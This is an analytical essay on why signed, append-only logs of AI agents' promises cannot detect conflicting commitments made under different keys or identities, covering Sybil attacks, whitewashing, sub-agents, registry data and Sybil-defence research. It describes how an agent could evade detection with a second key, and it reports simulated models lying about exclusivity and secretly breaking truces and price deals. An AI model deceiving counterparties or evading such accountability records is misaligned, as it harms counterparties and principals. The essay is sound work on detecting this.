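# Why logs of AI agents' promises miss conflicts made under different identities

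## What can a log of promises catch, and what does it assume about names?

An equivocation log is a shared record of promises that nobody can secretly edit afterwards, designed to expose a party that promises incompatible things to different people. Computer security has used related records for years, and designers have recently begun to build them for AI agents, which companies now let hire, pay and bargain with strangers. In *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) define such an agent as a large language model inside software that lets it plan a step, act with tools, observe the result and repeat. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. When all the agents in a system belong to one organisation, that organisation can look up who promised what. This is harder in what Reid and colleagues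 call an open environment, where agents meet over public infrastructure and no central authority governs them.

In an open environment, an agent needs a name that others can recognise from one day to the next. This name, or identity, can be an account, a registry number or, most often in these designs, a public key. Each public key is paired with a private key, which its holder keeps secret. Software uses the private key to sign a message, and anyone can use the public key to check that the signature fits the message and that the holder of the private key made it. Whoever signs under a public key today holds the same secret as whoever signed under it last month, so the key works as a name without any authority having to issue it. Anyone can also make a new key pair on a laptop in a fraction of a second.

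A commitment is a signed promise to do or not do something, recorded so that others can rely on it. The record is append-only, which usually means that each entry contains a hash (a short fingerprint) of the one before, so altering an old entry invalidates every later fingerprint. *From Cloud-Native to Trust-Native* (2025) proposes a system of this kind. Before joining shared work, each agent signs a statement of the rules it will follow. It then signs a log of what it did, and fingerprints of both go onto a shared ledger.

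Some broken promises come from confusion, and even a private list helps with those. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) describes models that kept their own ledger of what they owed and to whom. With the ledger, one small model, Qwen3.5-9B, went ahead with 6% of promises that someone entitled to cancel them had cancelled, down from 67%. Equivocation, or making incompatible commitments to different counterparties, is a different problem because the party at fault may gain from it. Andon Labs, a testing company, runs simulations in which models manage vending businesses for profit. Inc. reported that in one simulation Claude Opus 4.6 lied to suppliers about exclusivity. Its successor, Claude Opus 5, broke 11 truces with competitors across all runs, compared with two for GPT and one for Kimi, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. These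 businesses are simulated, with nothing real at stake, but they do show models making promises and then breaking them when there is money to be made by it.

### One slot, two buyers

Suppose a seller's agent rents out computing time and has one slot to offer, all of machine 7 from noon to six on Friday. Buyers want the slot only if nobody else is using the machine. Buyer A agrees to a price. The agent writes a promise that the slot goes to A alone, signs it under the seller's public key K1 and adds it to the log. A checks the signature, finds the entry in the log and pays.

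An hour later, buyer B offers more money for the same slot. Suppose the agent signs the same promise to B, again under K1. If it logs the promise, the log contains two incompatible promises signed with the same key, and anyone can use the signatures to prove the conflict without trusting A, B or whoever runs the log. If it doesn't log the promise, detecting the conflict depends on whether B checks the log.

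Using the example of a firm whose agent sends emails, Zhao (2026) argues in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that signatures and chained fingerprints protect the entries in a log but don't show whether any are missing. Checking that requires a second record that the agent does not write, which in the example is the mail gateway's. For promises, there is a simpler solution. The counterparty, B, can refuse to rely on any promise that isn't in the log, so an agent that wants B's money has to log its promise.

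Suppose the agent makes a second key pair, K2, before it answers B. It signs the promise to B under K2 and logs it, as B demands. B looks up K2 and finds a short, clean history. A watches K1 for a second sale and sees none. Both promises are in the log with valid signatures, and nobody following the procedure has reason to complain until Friday at noon.

### The same key and the same owner

Write an entry as a pair (k, c), where k is the public key that the signature fits and c is the commitment. Write c ⊥ c′ when nobody could keep both commitments. Deciding when that holds is a problem of its own, and here it can be taken as given. Let o(k) be the principal who controls key k. A reader of the log can run this test on two entries:

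flag = (c ⊥ c′) and (k = k′)

What A and B care about is something else:

equivocation = (c ⊥ c′) and (o(k) = o(k′))

The first line uses only what is in the log. The second uses the function o, which is not in the log, because a signature proves that someone holds a private key but not who holds it. As long as each key has a single controller, k = k′ implies o(k) = o(k′), so every flag is correct. The converse does not hold, because two different keys may have the same owner.

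| | One owner | Two owners |
|---|---|---|
| **Conflict under one key** | Equivocation, and the log exposes it | False accusation, through a stolen or shared key |
| **Conflict under two keys** | Equivocation, and the log misses it | No equivocation: a rival, a reseller or an impostor |

A reader of the log can distinguish the rows of this table but not the columns, and this causes nearly all the difficulty with equivocation logs.

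Two entries that promise machine 7 for the same Friday afternoon under different keys are grounds for a warning, but they cannot prove misconduct. If the log dropped the condition on keys and flagged every such pair, anyone who wanted to harm an honest seller could make a new key, promise the slot to a friend and put the seller under suspicion. A warning can still help B, who can search the log by machine instead of by key, find the earlier promise to A and ask about it before paying.

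Other promises can conflict without any warning in the log. Suppose the seller tells A "we supply nobody else in your industry this quarter" under K1, and tells B, A's competitor, the same thing under K2. These promises conflict only if K1 and K2 have the same owner, so a reader who cannot see owners cannot detect the conflict. The same problem affects all promises of exclusivity, of neutrality, or to stay out of a market, because they concern the promiser's own conduct and no machine number links them.

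### How two designs run the test

Wang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *AEP*, describe the Agent Exchange Protocol, a system in which privately owned agents find one another and trade pieces of memory or skills without a global registry. Each agent records its dealings in signed blocks. A block carries its own hash, the hashes of earlier blocks, an author identifier a, a logical clock reading, a sequence number s, a payload and a signature. The author raises s with every block it writes. An agent that receives a block checks the hash, the signature and the order of the numbers, and refuses anything from an author on its blacklist. The equivocation test is then very short. Two blocks b and b′ prove double-signing if

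b ≠ b′, a(b) = a(b′) and s(b) = s(b′).

Suppose the seller with one key records its promise to A as its seventh block. To show B a history without that promise, it has to sign a second block numbered 7. Agents pass blocks to each other by gossip, and the first agent to hold both versions has undeniable proof that the seller signed both. That agent blacklists the seller, rejects its future blocks and stops considering it as a partner.

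The test catches an author who keeps two histories but does not, by itself, catch one who makes conflicting promises within a single history. A seller who promises the slot to A in block 7 and to B in block 8 has numbered its blocks correctly and passes. The kinds of payload that Wang and colleagues list (capability announcements, claims about exchanges, reachability probes, trust updates, quality feedback and checkpoints) also do not include promises. Using AEP as an equivocation log would require adding a promise type and a second step to check each author's history for conflicts. That step is worth doing because the numbering guarantees that A and B are reading the same history.

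Alimoğlu (2026), in *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification*, tries to fix the same weakness in sequence numbers. The design records the input and output of each stage of an AI workflow. Besides a sequence number, each entry has an identifier computed from the workflow, the stage and the input, and the registry accepts only one entry per identifier from each recorder (the machine that ran the stage). A recorder therefore cannot file two conflicting results under one identifier, even with different sequence numbers. But Alimoğlu acknowledges that "two recorders can conflict about one logical execution". The limit applies to each recorder separately, and the registry does not show whether two recorders are the same party. A recorder that has lost contact with the ledger can also sign two versions and publish only one, so the ledger still looks consistent.

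AEP depends entirely on the author identifier a, which Wang and colleagues describe as "typically tied to the peer's self-certifying public identity". Self-certifying means that the name can be verified from the key itself, without an outside authority. Wang and colleagues do not discuss an owner with several such identities, and their section on limitations mainly covers the artificial test environment and the choice of thresholds.

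The robustness experiment does not cover this case, even though one attacker controls up to 40% of the agents in it. AEP did well in that experiment. The share of contacts that involved malicious agents fell from one half early in the run to zero late in the run, and task scores dropped by only 3.5%. But each of those agents hands out corrupted answers and so earns a bad record of its own. When an agent splits a double promise over two keys, K1 and K2, each key has a clean history, and the offence shows only when the two histories are taken together.

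*The Agent Record* (2026) is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone may submit to the body that standardises internet protocols. It goes further than a bare key by binding each agent's log to a handle, or chosen name, and binding keys to that handle. To add a key, the agent signs a line of text containing the handle and the new key. The log gains an entry whenever a key is bound, replaced or cancelled. In the deployment the draft describes, the registry signs a single fingerprint every five minutes, covering all entries so far. Independent witnesses check that each new fingerprint extends the last one they saw before adding their own signatures.

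One agent may hold several keys under one handle, so a reader can ask whether two conflicting entries have the same handle instead of the same key. That is a better test. A seller who replaces K1 with K2 under the same handle keeps its history, good and bad. But the draft has no rule about how many handles one party may register. What it promises is continuity, that the agent using a name today is the one that used it before. Whether two names belong to two different parties is a separate question, which the draft leaves alone. (It does use the word "equivocation", for a registry that shows different logs to different readers. The witnesses guard against that, and it has nothing to do with an agent's conflicting promises.)

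The draft discusses the opposite error more openly, where several parties control one key. Registries must publish how each key is kept, for instance by the agent itself, a platform, a household or several holders jointly. Until a stolen key is cancelled, the thief's signatures look exactly like the agent's, and the draft acknowledges that "this window cannot be closed, only bounded". A flag under one key is therefore very strong evidence against whoever controls the key, but somewhat weaker evidence against the principal named on it. The system is also young and serves a community of a little over 600 agents. As of August 2026, no independent team had rebuilt its verifier from the text.

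### Names that come from outside the log

*The Agent Record* bases its design on Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity to browsers. The mechanisms are nearly identical, with the same trees of fingerprints and the same kind of proof that a log has only grown, but the names in the logs are quite different.

A website certificate ties a key to a domain name, and registries give each domain name to a single holder at a time. Browser makers decide which certificate authorities to trust. A domain's owner can therefore watch the logs for certificates it never requested and see which authority is to blame. Nobody has to know whether one company owns two domains, because the offence involves only one name. Copying the log for agents' promises does not copy these controls on names. An agent supplies its own name and can use another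 tomorrow, so detecting a conflict between promises made under two names requires knowing that one owner is behind both.

For some promises, designers could use names assigned by an outsider. If the data centre that houses machine 7 certified which key may sell time on it, a promise of the slot under K2 would fail at once, whoever owned K2. Alimoğlu's design lacks a similar check because it does not assume a signature from the party that ordered the computation. Outside certification works for things that an outsider already numbers and assigns, but it does not help with a promise such as "we supply nobody else in your industry".

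In *AGTP Transparency Log Protocol* (Hood, 2026), an outside governance platform issues each agent's identifier and signs every log entry about it, and the agent cannot write to the log. This is closer to how Certificate Transparency works, and a platform that knows its customers could presumably connect two identifiers that belong to one of them. But the events the log must accept are the creation, suspension, reinstatement, deprecation and revocation of an identity, and promises are not among them. Hood also leaves identity across platforms to a later version, so a seller with one agent on each of two platforms would still have two unconnected identifiers, like K1 and K2.

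### Several names at once, a new name afterwards, and names for helpers

The seller who answers A under K1 and B under K2 is mounting a Sybil attack, in which one party acts under several identities as if they were separate parties. The computer scientist John Douceur named the attack in 2002 and argued that a system without a central authority can almost never rule it out. No two entries in the log ever pass the test, so the log contains no evidence of the attack. Roughly, if a double promise brings the seller a gain g, the log exposes it with probability q, and exposure brings a penalty F, then the threat deters only when qF is greater than g. If the seller uses two keys from the start, q is zero, and no penalty is harsh enough to deter the double promise.

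On Friday, B finds that machine 7 is busy. B can then show that K2 broke a promise, and K2's reputation suffers. But K2 was disposable, and B has no evidence linking it to K1. K1 delivered to A as promised, so its record improves slightly. A seller who makes the promises it means to keep under one key and the rest under others will end up with an excellent reputation under the first key, which the log will have helped to build. If the promise is one of exclusivity, B may never learn that it was broken.

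Whitewashing means dropping an identity with a bad record and returning under a new one. Suppose the seller carelessly made both promises under K1. Somebody found the pair in the log, the proof is permanent, and every careful agent has blacklisted K1. The seller then abandons K1 and comes back as K3. Detection succeeded, but the penalty failed because it fell on an identity the seller no longer wanted. The chance of detection, q, may be close to one, but the penalty, F, can never exceed what the old identity was worth to its owner. That is not much for a cheap pseudonym, an identity that is easy to obtain and abandon. Whitewashing is still more tractable than the Sybil attack, because anything that makes an established identity more valuable raises F. Raising F does not deter a Sybil attacker who is never exposed.

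Other agents also cannot simply treat every new name as a returning cheat. Under the rules of *The Agent Record*, an agent that loses all its keys without having arranged for recovery cannot get its old identity back, so an honest agent after an accident looks just like a whitewasher. Under AEP, an agent that knows a peer only from gossip counts just 0.3 of that peer's trust score. This discount ends once verified evidence, such as a signed handshake, shows that the peer is reachable, but a returning K3 can complete a handshake as easily as any other agent.

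Sub-agents create a third gap, which can arise without any dishonesty. A sub-agent is an agent that another agent starts to do part of its work. The seller's agent might start one to handle A and another to handle B, each with its own key and neither reading the other's commitments, and both might sell machine 7. The log would look the same as in the Sybil case, with two keys and no flag, but the seller has hidden nothing and may not know about the conflict. The software that started the sub-agents has records linking the two keys, but the log has nowhere to record that link. Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, find that existing audit mechanisms often capture isolated events and do not consistently represent who delegated what to whom. *The Agent Record* has a label, "session_delegated", that a registry can attach to a key,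 but it does not define what a promise made under such a key commits anyone to.

An honest seller could close this gap by having its main agent sign a statement that names each sub-agent's key, so that the test could check all the seller's keys together, but a dishonest seller would leave out the key it used for B, or name it and later claim that the sub-agent had no authority to sell anything.

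## How does one principal come to speak through many agents and keys?

The seller of machine 7 made its second key to cheat, but most second keys are made for innocent reasons. Companies replace keys for safety, run several copies of an agent because one is too slow, and use separate names with separate customers for privacy. Each of these practices puts several names for one principal into a log. A reader therefore can't infer dishonesty from the presence of many names, and a dishonest seller can easily hide among honest ones.

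### Keys that come and go

The simplest way is to make another key pair. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, has developed a kind of name based on this, called a decentralised identifier, or DID. A DID is a string of text that leads to a short document, which typically lists the public keys its controller can use. Sporny, Longley and colleagues (2026) explain in *Decentralized Identifiers (DIDs) v1.1* that each person or organisation can have as many DIDs as it needs to keep its identities and dealings apart. Software can compute some kinds of DID directly from a key without registering them, so only the owner knows how many exist. A controller may list its other names in the document's optional "alsoKnownAs" field, but Sporny and colleagues warn against trusting this field without further checks. The field helps readers connect the names of sellers who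 want them connected.

Key rotation means replacing a key, usually while keeping the name. The controller adds a new key to the document and then retires the old one. W3C's *Controlled Identifiers v1.0*, a May 2025 standard, explains that frequent rotation reduces the value of any one stolen key. Suppose the seller promises Friday's slot to A on Monday under K1, rotates to K2 on Tuesday, and promises the slot to B on Wednesday. Comparing keys misses the conflict, but comparing DIDs, like comparing handles in *The Agent Record*, finds it, provided that the reader can learn which keys the DID had on Monday. Some systems keep old versions of the document, but others return only the current one, which may no longer list K1. If the DID was computed from K1, replacing the key also changes the DID.

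Companies also give running software credentials that expire within hours or minutes, so that a stolen one soon becomes useless. According to Reid and colleagues, current decentralised systems also let credentials expire quickly and issue new ones often because, without a central provider in touch with everyone who might check a credential, nobody can reliably announce that it has been cancelled. The researchers add that this works badly for long-running agents. It also works badly for promises, which often outlast the credential. An agent that gets a new key every hour will go through 72 of them between noon on Tuesday and noon on Friday. A reader can still connect these keys if every credential carries the same name, but if the log stores only keys, one agent looks like dozens of parties.

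### Copies and helpers

An agent is software, so a company can run the same one many times. Reid and colleagues describe each running copy as a distinct agent with its own context, the information the model is currently working from. A copy has no record of what the other copies have promised unless the company's software provides it. The copies also share any flaws in their design. If the instructions omit the booking calendar, no copy will check it before selling machine 7.

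Suppose the seller runs forty copies of its agent on a busy day. If they all sign with K1, the log can expose a conflict between promises made by any two copies, even if neither knew about it. But a careful security engineer would prefer to give each copy its own key, so that if one key is stolen, the company can cancel it without stopping the other thirty-nine copies. Separate keys remove the only link the log could have used to connect the copies' promises.

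Sub-agents multiply names by task in the same way. When Reid and colleagues surveyed industry practice in mid-2026, commercial coding agents were already starting workers to handle parts of a job in parallel. Outside coding, they found that organisations rarely connected agents by design, so this route is probably still narrow in commerce. It could widen quickly, since starting a sub-agent takes no more than a line of instructions. A worker's key might sign a single promise and never appear again. (Whether that promise binds the principal is a legal question of its own.)

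### A different name for every counterparty

Using a separate identifier for each relationship causes the most trouble for a log, but standards bodies recommend it. Anyone who uses the same name everywhere lets others correlate their dealings. If a manufacturer's agent uses one name to ask three suppliers for quotes on an unusual part, the suppliers can compare the requests and perhaps guess at an unannounced product. To prevent this, W3C suggests pairwise identifiers, each unique to one relationship or area of interaction, so that "each identifier acts as a pseudonym". A controller then shares an identifier with more than one party only when it wants them to recognise the controller.

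Anyone can link separate names if the documents behind them list the same key. W3C therefore advises using separate keys as well as separate names for each relationship. The standard does not require any of this, but Sporny and colleagues direct readers of the DID specification to the guidance.

The advice has a precise effect on the log's test. Write κ(p, X) for the key that principal p uses with counterparty X. A principal that follows the advice fully has

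κ(p, A) ≠ κ(p, B) whenever A ≠ B.

Equivocation involves at least two counterparties, so under this rule the incompatible commitments always have different keys. The condition k = k′ in the log's test therefore never holds, and the log cannot flag this principal for equivocation. An honest principal that follows the advice leaves the same kind of record, with many keys and one counterparty for each.

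The US government's catalogue of security controls includes a similar measure. As CSF Tools' *IA-4(8): Pairwise Pseudonymous Identifiers* reproduces it, an identity provider (a service that vouches for users to other organisations) generates a different, unguessable identifier for a user at each organisation that relies on the provider. The measure is optional, and organisations may share an identifier if they can show an operational need to correlate users or if everyone involved consents.

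The important difference is who can connect the names. An identity provider that issues them can keep a record of which ones belong together, and could in principle use it to look for conflicting promises. When a principal generates its own identifiers, only the principal has that record. (Some cryptographic methods aim to reveal a conflict without revealing the owner, but they need more machinery than a plain pair of keys.)

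The conflict between privacy and the log is also less severe for some parties than for others. A business that sells machine time usually wants a public name, because a pairwise name carries no reputation to the next customer. W3C's advice allows a controller to publish an identifier openly when it wants recognition. A log's operator could ask sellers for public names and let buyers keep their privacy, though a seller could still have two public names.

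### A registry with 173,000 agents

The best data on how many identities agent owners hold in practice come from ERC-8004, a standard for registering AI agents on blockchains (shared ledgers that anyone can write to for a fee). It launched on Ethereum on 29 January 2026, and on BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base a few days later. Registering an agent creates a numbered token in a wallet, which is an account controlled by a private key. The owner can attach a file that describes the agent and how to reach it, and can transfer the token to someone else. A second registry stores ratings of agents.

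In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every registration and rating on the three blockchains up to 13 May 2026 and counted 173,473 registrations.

| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Registrations** | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| **Share registered in batches** | 48.3% | under 0.1% | 7.8% |
| **Share held by the top 1% of wallets** | 58.5% | 12.1% | 54.9% |
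| **Share with a valid file and a declared service** | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| **Median cost of submitting a rating** | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| **Share of reviewers flagged as Sybils** | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| **Share of rated agents with no ratings left after removing Sybils' ratings** | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

On Ethereum, 446 transactions each registered a batch of several agents, for a total of 15,607 agents. The largest batch contained 182. Agent ownership is very concentrated on Ethereum and Base. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every wallet holds the same number of agents and approaches 1 when one wallet holds nearly all of them, was 0.733 on Ethereum and 0.708 on Base.

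On BSC it was only 0.133, which looks like a market with many small owners. But wallets are as easy to make as keys, and Xiong and colleagues also found that 49,187 registrations share the same description of an AI trading agent. Nearly all of these are on BSC, where they make up about half the total. They might belong to thousands of customers who bought the same product, or to a few parties with thousands of wallets each. You can't tell which by counting wallets, for the same reason that you can't tell from a log whether K1 and K2 have the same owner.

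Registrations can also be concentrated at a few addresses for innocent reasons, such as a platform registering agents for its customers. Xiong and colleagues examined the 50 addresses on each blockchain that received the most new registrations. One of these, linked to a platform called Nookplot, received 6,975 agents and transferred 6,909 of them to separate addresses. Another platform, Olas, holds 605 registrations in a shared contract, each tied to a different service. In the raw data, such platforms look the same as a single owner with many agents. The platforms that Xiong and colleagues could identify account for a fifth of the registrations in this sample but only 5.6% of all registrations, so much of the concentration remains unexplained.

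Most of the registered agents do not seem to be working agents. On Ethereum, 53% of registrations never had a file attached, and on Base 37% never did. Based on the rounded percentages in the table, roughly 12,000 of the 173,000 have a valid file that declares a service, and a declaration doesn't prove that anything responds. The total is therefore better evidence of how cheaply people can acquire names in bulk than of how many agents are making promises.

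An agent also gets several names in the registry when its owner registers it on more than one blockchain, because each blockchain assigns its own number. Owners can list an agent's other registrations in its file, but nobody verifies the list, and only 629 agents declare two or more registrations. Xiong and colleagues compared the ratings of 159 agents rated on both BSC and Base and found no correlation between the two sets of scores, so a bad record on one blockchain did not follow an agent to the other.

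### Who writes the ratings

ERC-8004, a system people already use, has the same problem as the log. It forbids owners from rating their own agents, but the software enforces this by comparing addresses, so a rating from the owner's second wallet is accepted. Reviewers also don't have to show that they dealt with the agent, and at least 98.7% of the ratings on each blockchain included neither proof of payment nor a link to a task.

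Posting a rating costs only the transaction fee, which at the median was about five cents on Ethereum and under half a cent on BSC and Base. For the median agent, one more top rating was enough to raise its average to 90 out of 100. Among agents on Base whose payments Xiong and colleagues could trace, the median agent had received $0.70, or 259 times the cost of that rating.

A new wallet needs some of the blockchain's own currency to pay fees, and somebody has to send it. To find Sybils, Xiong and colleagues traced each reviewer's wallet to the account that first funded it, then to the account that first funded that one, and so on. They grouped reviewers whose funding led back to the same source, including across blockchains, and flagged them as Sybils. When they removed the flagged ratings and recalculated every agent's score, 24,822 of the 28,592 rated agents on Base had no ratings left.

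The percentages of reviewers need care because the groups differ so much in size. BSC had only 76 reviewers, and the roughly 45 who were flagged wrote 96.3% of its ratings. One source funded 20 wallets that wrote 21,863 ratings of only 312 agents.

A common source of funds is good evidence of a common owner, but not proof. An exchange, for example, may send first deposits to thousands of unrelated customers. Xiong and colleagues exclude funders that are smart contracts (programs that run on the blockchain), but exchanges often pay out from ordinary wallets, and any such wallet left in the data would make unrelated customers look like one owner. The method can also miss an owner whose wallets are funded from unrelated sources. The true shares could therefore be higher or lower than the reported ones.

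Behaviour can strengthen the case that wallets share an operator. On Base, one operator funded 80 wallets that each gave the top score to ten agents, and 79 of these wallets did nothing afterwards. Eighty independent customers would be very unlikely to do this. The flagged reviewers' overall effect on scores differed by chain. Among agents that kept some other ratings, removing the flagged ones lowered the median Ethereum agent's score by 11 points, which is consistent with inflation. The same step raised scores on BSC by a median of 9.1 points and barely changed them on Base. Xiong and colleagues interpret the pattern in the largest groups as automated seeding of reputations, but an automated service that used many wallets to score every agent it could find might produce much the same pattern. In either case, it would be a mistake to count the scores as independent opinions.

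Such tracing may not be possible for a log of promises. These reviewers left a trail because they had to pay fees on a public ledger, but signing promises with a key requires no payment.

### Eighty-eight agents per owner

Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post, comment and vote, attracted wide attention in early 2026 and advertised 1.5 million registered agents. Researchers at the security company Wiz discovered that anyone on the internet could access its database. According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, the database showed only about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 agents each. Moltbook did little to limit registrations and could not check whether an "agent" was an AI system or a person with a script. Fortune (2026) quotes Gal Nagli, who wrote up Wiz's findings, describing the network as "largely humans operating fleets of bots".

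A few owners with very large fleets could produce an average of 88 agents per owner, so a typical owner may have had far fewer. The owners are also counted by account, and one person may have opened several, so there may have been fewer people than owners. Reid and colleagues cite Moltbook as some evidence of identity fabrication, which reads a little too much into the ratio. Running 88 agents is a Sybil attack only if the owner presents them as separate parties, and we can't tell from the figures how many owners did. Wiz attributes the lack of safeguards largely to how new such platforms are.

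Moltbook's database linked agents to owner accounts, which an equivocation log does not do. The company could therefore have checked whether two agents had the same owner, at least to the extent that the accounts showed who really owned the agents.

### Have agents made conflicting promises?

Moltbook's ownership figures and the ERC-8004 data show that many owners hold a large number of identities, and the ratings suggest that some use them to appear as a crowd. Neither source covers promises, so neither shows owners making incompatible commitments under those identities. The available evidence of AI agents breaking promises in business comes from simulations, and it includes no documented case of an agent in a live market promising the same thing to two parties.

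The nearest case is from Andon Labs' vending simulation with Claude Opus 4.6. Inc. quotes the model telling a supplier, also played by an AI model, that "I'd be ordering everything from you exclusively". According to the website Claude World, the model had ordered from the supplier's competitors, placed only one more order with this supplier, and obtained a 40% price cut. This second-hand account describes a false claim of exclusivity, but not equivocation in the strict sense, because what the model told one supplier conflicted with its purchases from others. The account doesn't describe the model promising exclusivity to two suppliers, or using a second name to do so.

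In Andon Labs' later simulation, competing models could email each other under pseudonyms, as Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Claude Opus 5 signed price-fixing agreements while secretly lowering its own prices, according to *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026). Both models broke their promises through the prices they charged, so a log that holds only promises would show nothing wrong, even if each model had signed everything with one key. Real sellers would also be unlikely to record a price-fixing agreement, because such agreements are illegal in most countries.

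These simulations make it plausible that a model working for profit would promise one slot to two buyers. Whether it would think of using a second name is a separate question. Researchers could test this fairly easily by giving a model something that only one buyer can have, letting it open extra accounts, and recording which account signs each promise.

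## Can anyone tell, without an authority, that two keys have one owner?

Nobody has found a reliable way to do this without an authority. Computer scientists first met the problem in file-sharing networks, where spare copies of a file are useful only if the computers storing them belong to different people. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) shows that a computer can almost never be sure that two strangers on a network are different parties unless some authority vouches for their names. Later researchers mostly tried to limit the damage that fake identities do, or to guess who owns them from how the identities behave. These methods work fairly well against many fake identities, but much less well against a seller who needs only two.

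### Douceur's four lemmas

The model's assumptions are chosen to favor the defender. The network delivers every message to everyone within a fixed time, and nobody can block anyone else. An honest party presents one identity, such as the fingerprint of a public key, while a dishonest party may present many. One honest party, l, has to decide which identities to accept. If l can't tell strangers apart under these conditions, it will do no better on the real internet.

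Since l receives only messages, it can test only what the senders can do. For example, l can send each identity a random number y and ask for two values, x and z, such that the hash of x, y and z joined together ends in n zeros. The sender can find them only by trial and error, and each extra zero doubles the work, but l can check an answer in one step. A party with two identities has to solve two puzzles in the time allowed for one. l can also test storage or speed of reply, or accept an identity because v already accepted identities vouch for it.

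| Lemma | How l checks identities | What dishonest parties can obtain | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | Tests everyone's resources at the same moment | r identities for a party with r times the resources of the weakest party that l must admit | A firm with 50 servers gets 50 identities if the weakest honest member has one server |
| **2** | Tests resources at different moments | Any number | A laptop solves a puzzle for K1 at noon and another for K2 at one o'clock |
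| **3** | Accepts anyone with v vouchers | Any number, if v parties collude, or if f colluders together have the resources of v + f of the weakest parties | With v = 10, ten colluders are enough, or one party with eleven times the minimum |
| **4** | Accepts anyone with v vouchers, while N honest parties run their tests at different moments | N/v identities, rounded down, even for a party with minimum resources | With N = 1,000 and v = 10, the party gets 100 |

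Lemma 1 holds because the puzzle has to be easy enough for the weakest honest member, so a member with r times the computing power can solve r puzzles at once. Lemma 2 holds because a computer that has finished one puzzle can start another. Storage is a partial exception because l can keep asking each identity for pieces of the data it was told to store, but honest members then have to give up most of their disk space to keep their identities.

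The proof of Lemma 4 closely resembles the trick with machine 7. The dishonest party divides the 1,000 honest parties into 100 groups of ten. It presents its first identity to the first group and uses all its resources to pass that group's tests. It then does the same with a second identity and the second group, and so on. Ten honest parties vouch for each identity, so l accepts all 100, although none of those parties has met more than one of them. The seller does the same by showing K1 to A and K2 to B. So does an honest company that follows the W3C's privacy advice by using a new name for every counterparty.

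Requiring 501 vouchers would stop this construction, because 1,000 parties cannot form two separate groups of 501. But every honest newcomer would then have to satisfy more than half the network, and a party with twice the minimum resources could still get two identities accepted. Douceur concludes that resource tests work only if everyone has nearly equal resources, everyone tests all identities simultaneously, and the number of vouchers required exceeds the number of dishonest parties. No large open system meets these conditions.

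The lemmas cover strangers who reveal nothing except messages and resources, so they do not rule out other evidence of common ownership. Real sellers also have customers, payment histories and habits, and the methods developed after Douceur use these.

### Two identities are enough

Most Sybil defences try to stop one party from holding a large share of the identities. This makes sense for voting or storage, because these systems must tolerate some dishonest members anyway. Many protocols work as long as fewer than a third of the members are dishonest. If each dishonest party can obtain two identities, these protocols tolerate only a sixth, which Douceur says may be acceptable in some systems.

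A log of promises has no such margin. Let s be the number of identities that the seller can get accepted, out of n in total. The vote is safe while s/n stays below one third, but the log's test is safe only if s = 1. A defence that cuts the seller from a million identities to ten solves the voting problem, but the seller needs only two to make conflicting promises that the log misses. By Lemma 1, even a perfectly run resource test reduces s to one only if no seller has twice the resources of the weakest, and businesses that sell computing time differ by far more than that.

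### Using trust between people

*SybilGuard* (Yu, Kaminsky and colleagues, 2008) relies on other people's trust, which a cheat cannot create as easily as keys. The paper describes a network in which people who know each other form links.

1. Two friends agree on a secret password, perhaps by phone. A link between an honest person and a cheat is an attack edge. The cheat can pass the password to a thousand fake identities, but the honest friend still has one password and so one link.
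2. Each member fixes a random rule that pairs every incoming link with an outgoing one. Following these rules for w steps gives a "random route". Two routes that cross the same link in the same direction stay together from then on.
3. Each member registers a public key with everyone along its routes.
4. To check a stranger, a member looks for places where their routes cross, and asks whoever is at the crossing whether the stranger's key is registered there. It accepts the stranger if most of its own routes give a positive result.

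Routes from fake identities can reach honest members only through attack edges, where they merge. Each attack edge admits at most *w* keys, so if there are *a* attack edges, an honest member will, with high probability, accept at most *a* × *w* fake identities. In a simulated network of a million people, *w* was about 2,000. Even with 2,500 attack edges, honest members accepted one another 99.8% of the time.

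*SybilLimit* (Yu, Gibbons and colleagues, 2008) calculates that, at two thousand fakes per attack edge, about 500 attack edges would let the fakes outnumber a million honest members. Its improved protocol accepts only about ten fakes per edge, so an attacker would need nearly 100,000 edges. The paper also proves that no protocol of this type can make the number per edge approach zero.

A limit of ten fake identities per edge is excellent for voting. For promises, even one per edge would be too many, because a real business has more than one honest contact. A's friends could know the seller as K1 while B's friends know it as K2. SybilGuard would not expose this afterwards either, because it limits the number of fake identities without identifying them.

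How well fake identities can be detected from social links also depends heavily on the shape of the network. Viswanath, Post and colleagues (2010), in *An Analysis of Social Network-Based Sybil Defenses*, compared SybilGuard, SybilLimit and two similar schemes, and found that all four basically pick out the community around the member doing the checking. In one experiment, they gradually rearranged the links among 512 honest members until the members formed two communities joined by only five links. They attached 256 fake members through 40 links. As the communities separated, all four schemes became little better than random at telling honest members from fakes. Across eight real networks, the schemes tended to be less accurate where communities were stronger (correlation −0.81).

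This would probably matter for companies, which mostly deal with others in their own trade and region. An honest supplier from a distant industry, like a fake identity, has few links to the buyer's circle.

### Limiting losses instead of finding owners

*Exploring the design space of social network-based Sybil defenses* (Viswanath, Mondal and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes detecting Sybils from what it calls Sybil tolerance. A tolerant system is meant to ensure that a person with a thousand identities can do no more than the same person with one, without labeling anyone. Two designs from late 2026 apply this idea to AI agents, and both rely on maximum flow, the largest amount that can pass through a network whose links have limited capacity.

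In AgentValve, the capacity of a link is the amount of money that one agent's trust in another can support. Zhang, Luo and Kate (2026), in *AgentValve*, allow a payment only if paths from buyer to seller have enough free capacity to carry it. Suppose two links, worth $10 each, lead from honest agents to a cheat's cluster of identities. The cheat can add identities and declare unlimited trust among them, but every honest payment still has to cross one of those two links, so no more than $20 can be at risk at once. In general,

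L(t) ≤ C(t),

where L(t) is the most that honest agents can lose at time t and C(t) is the total capacity of the links from honest agents to dishonest ones.

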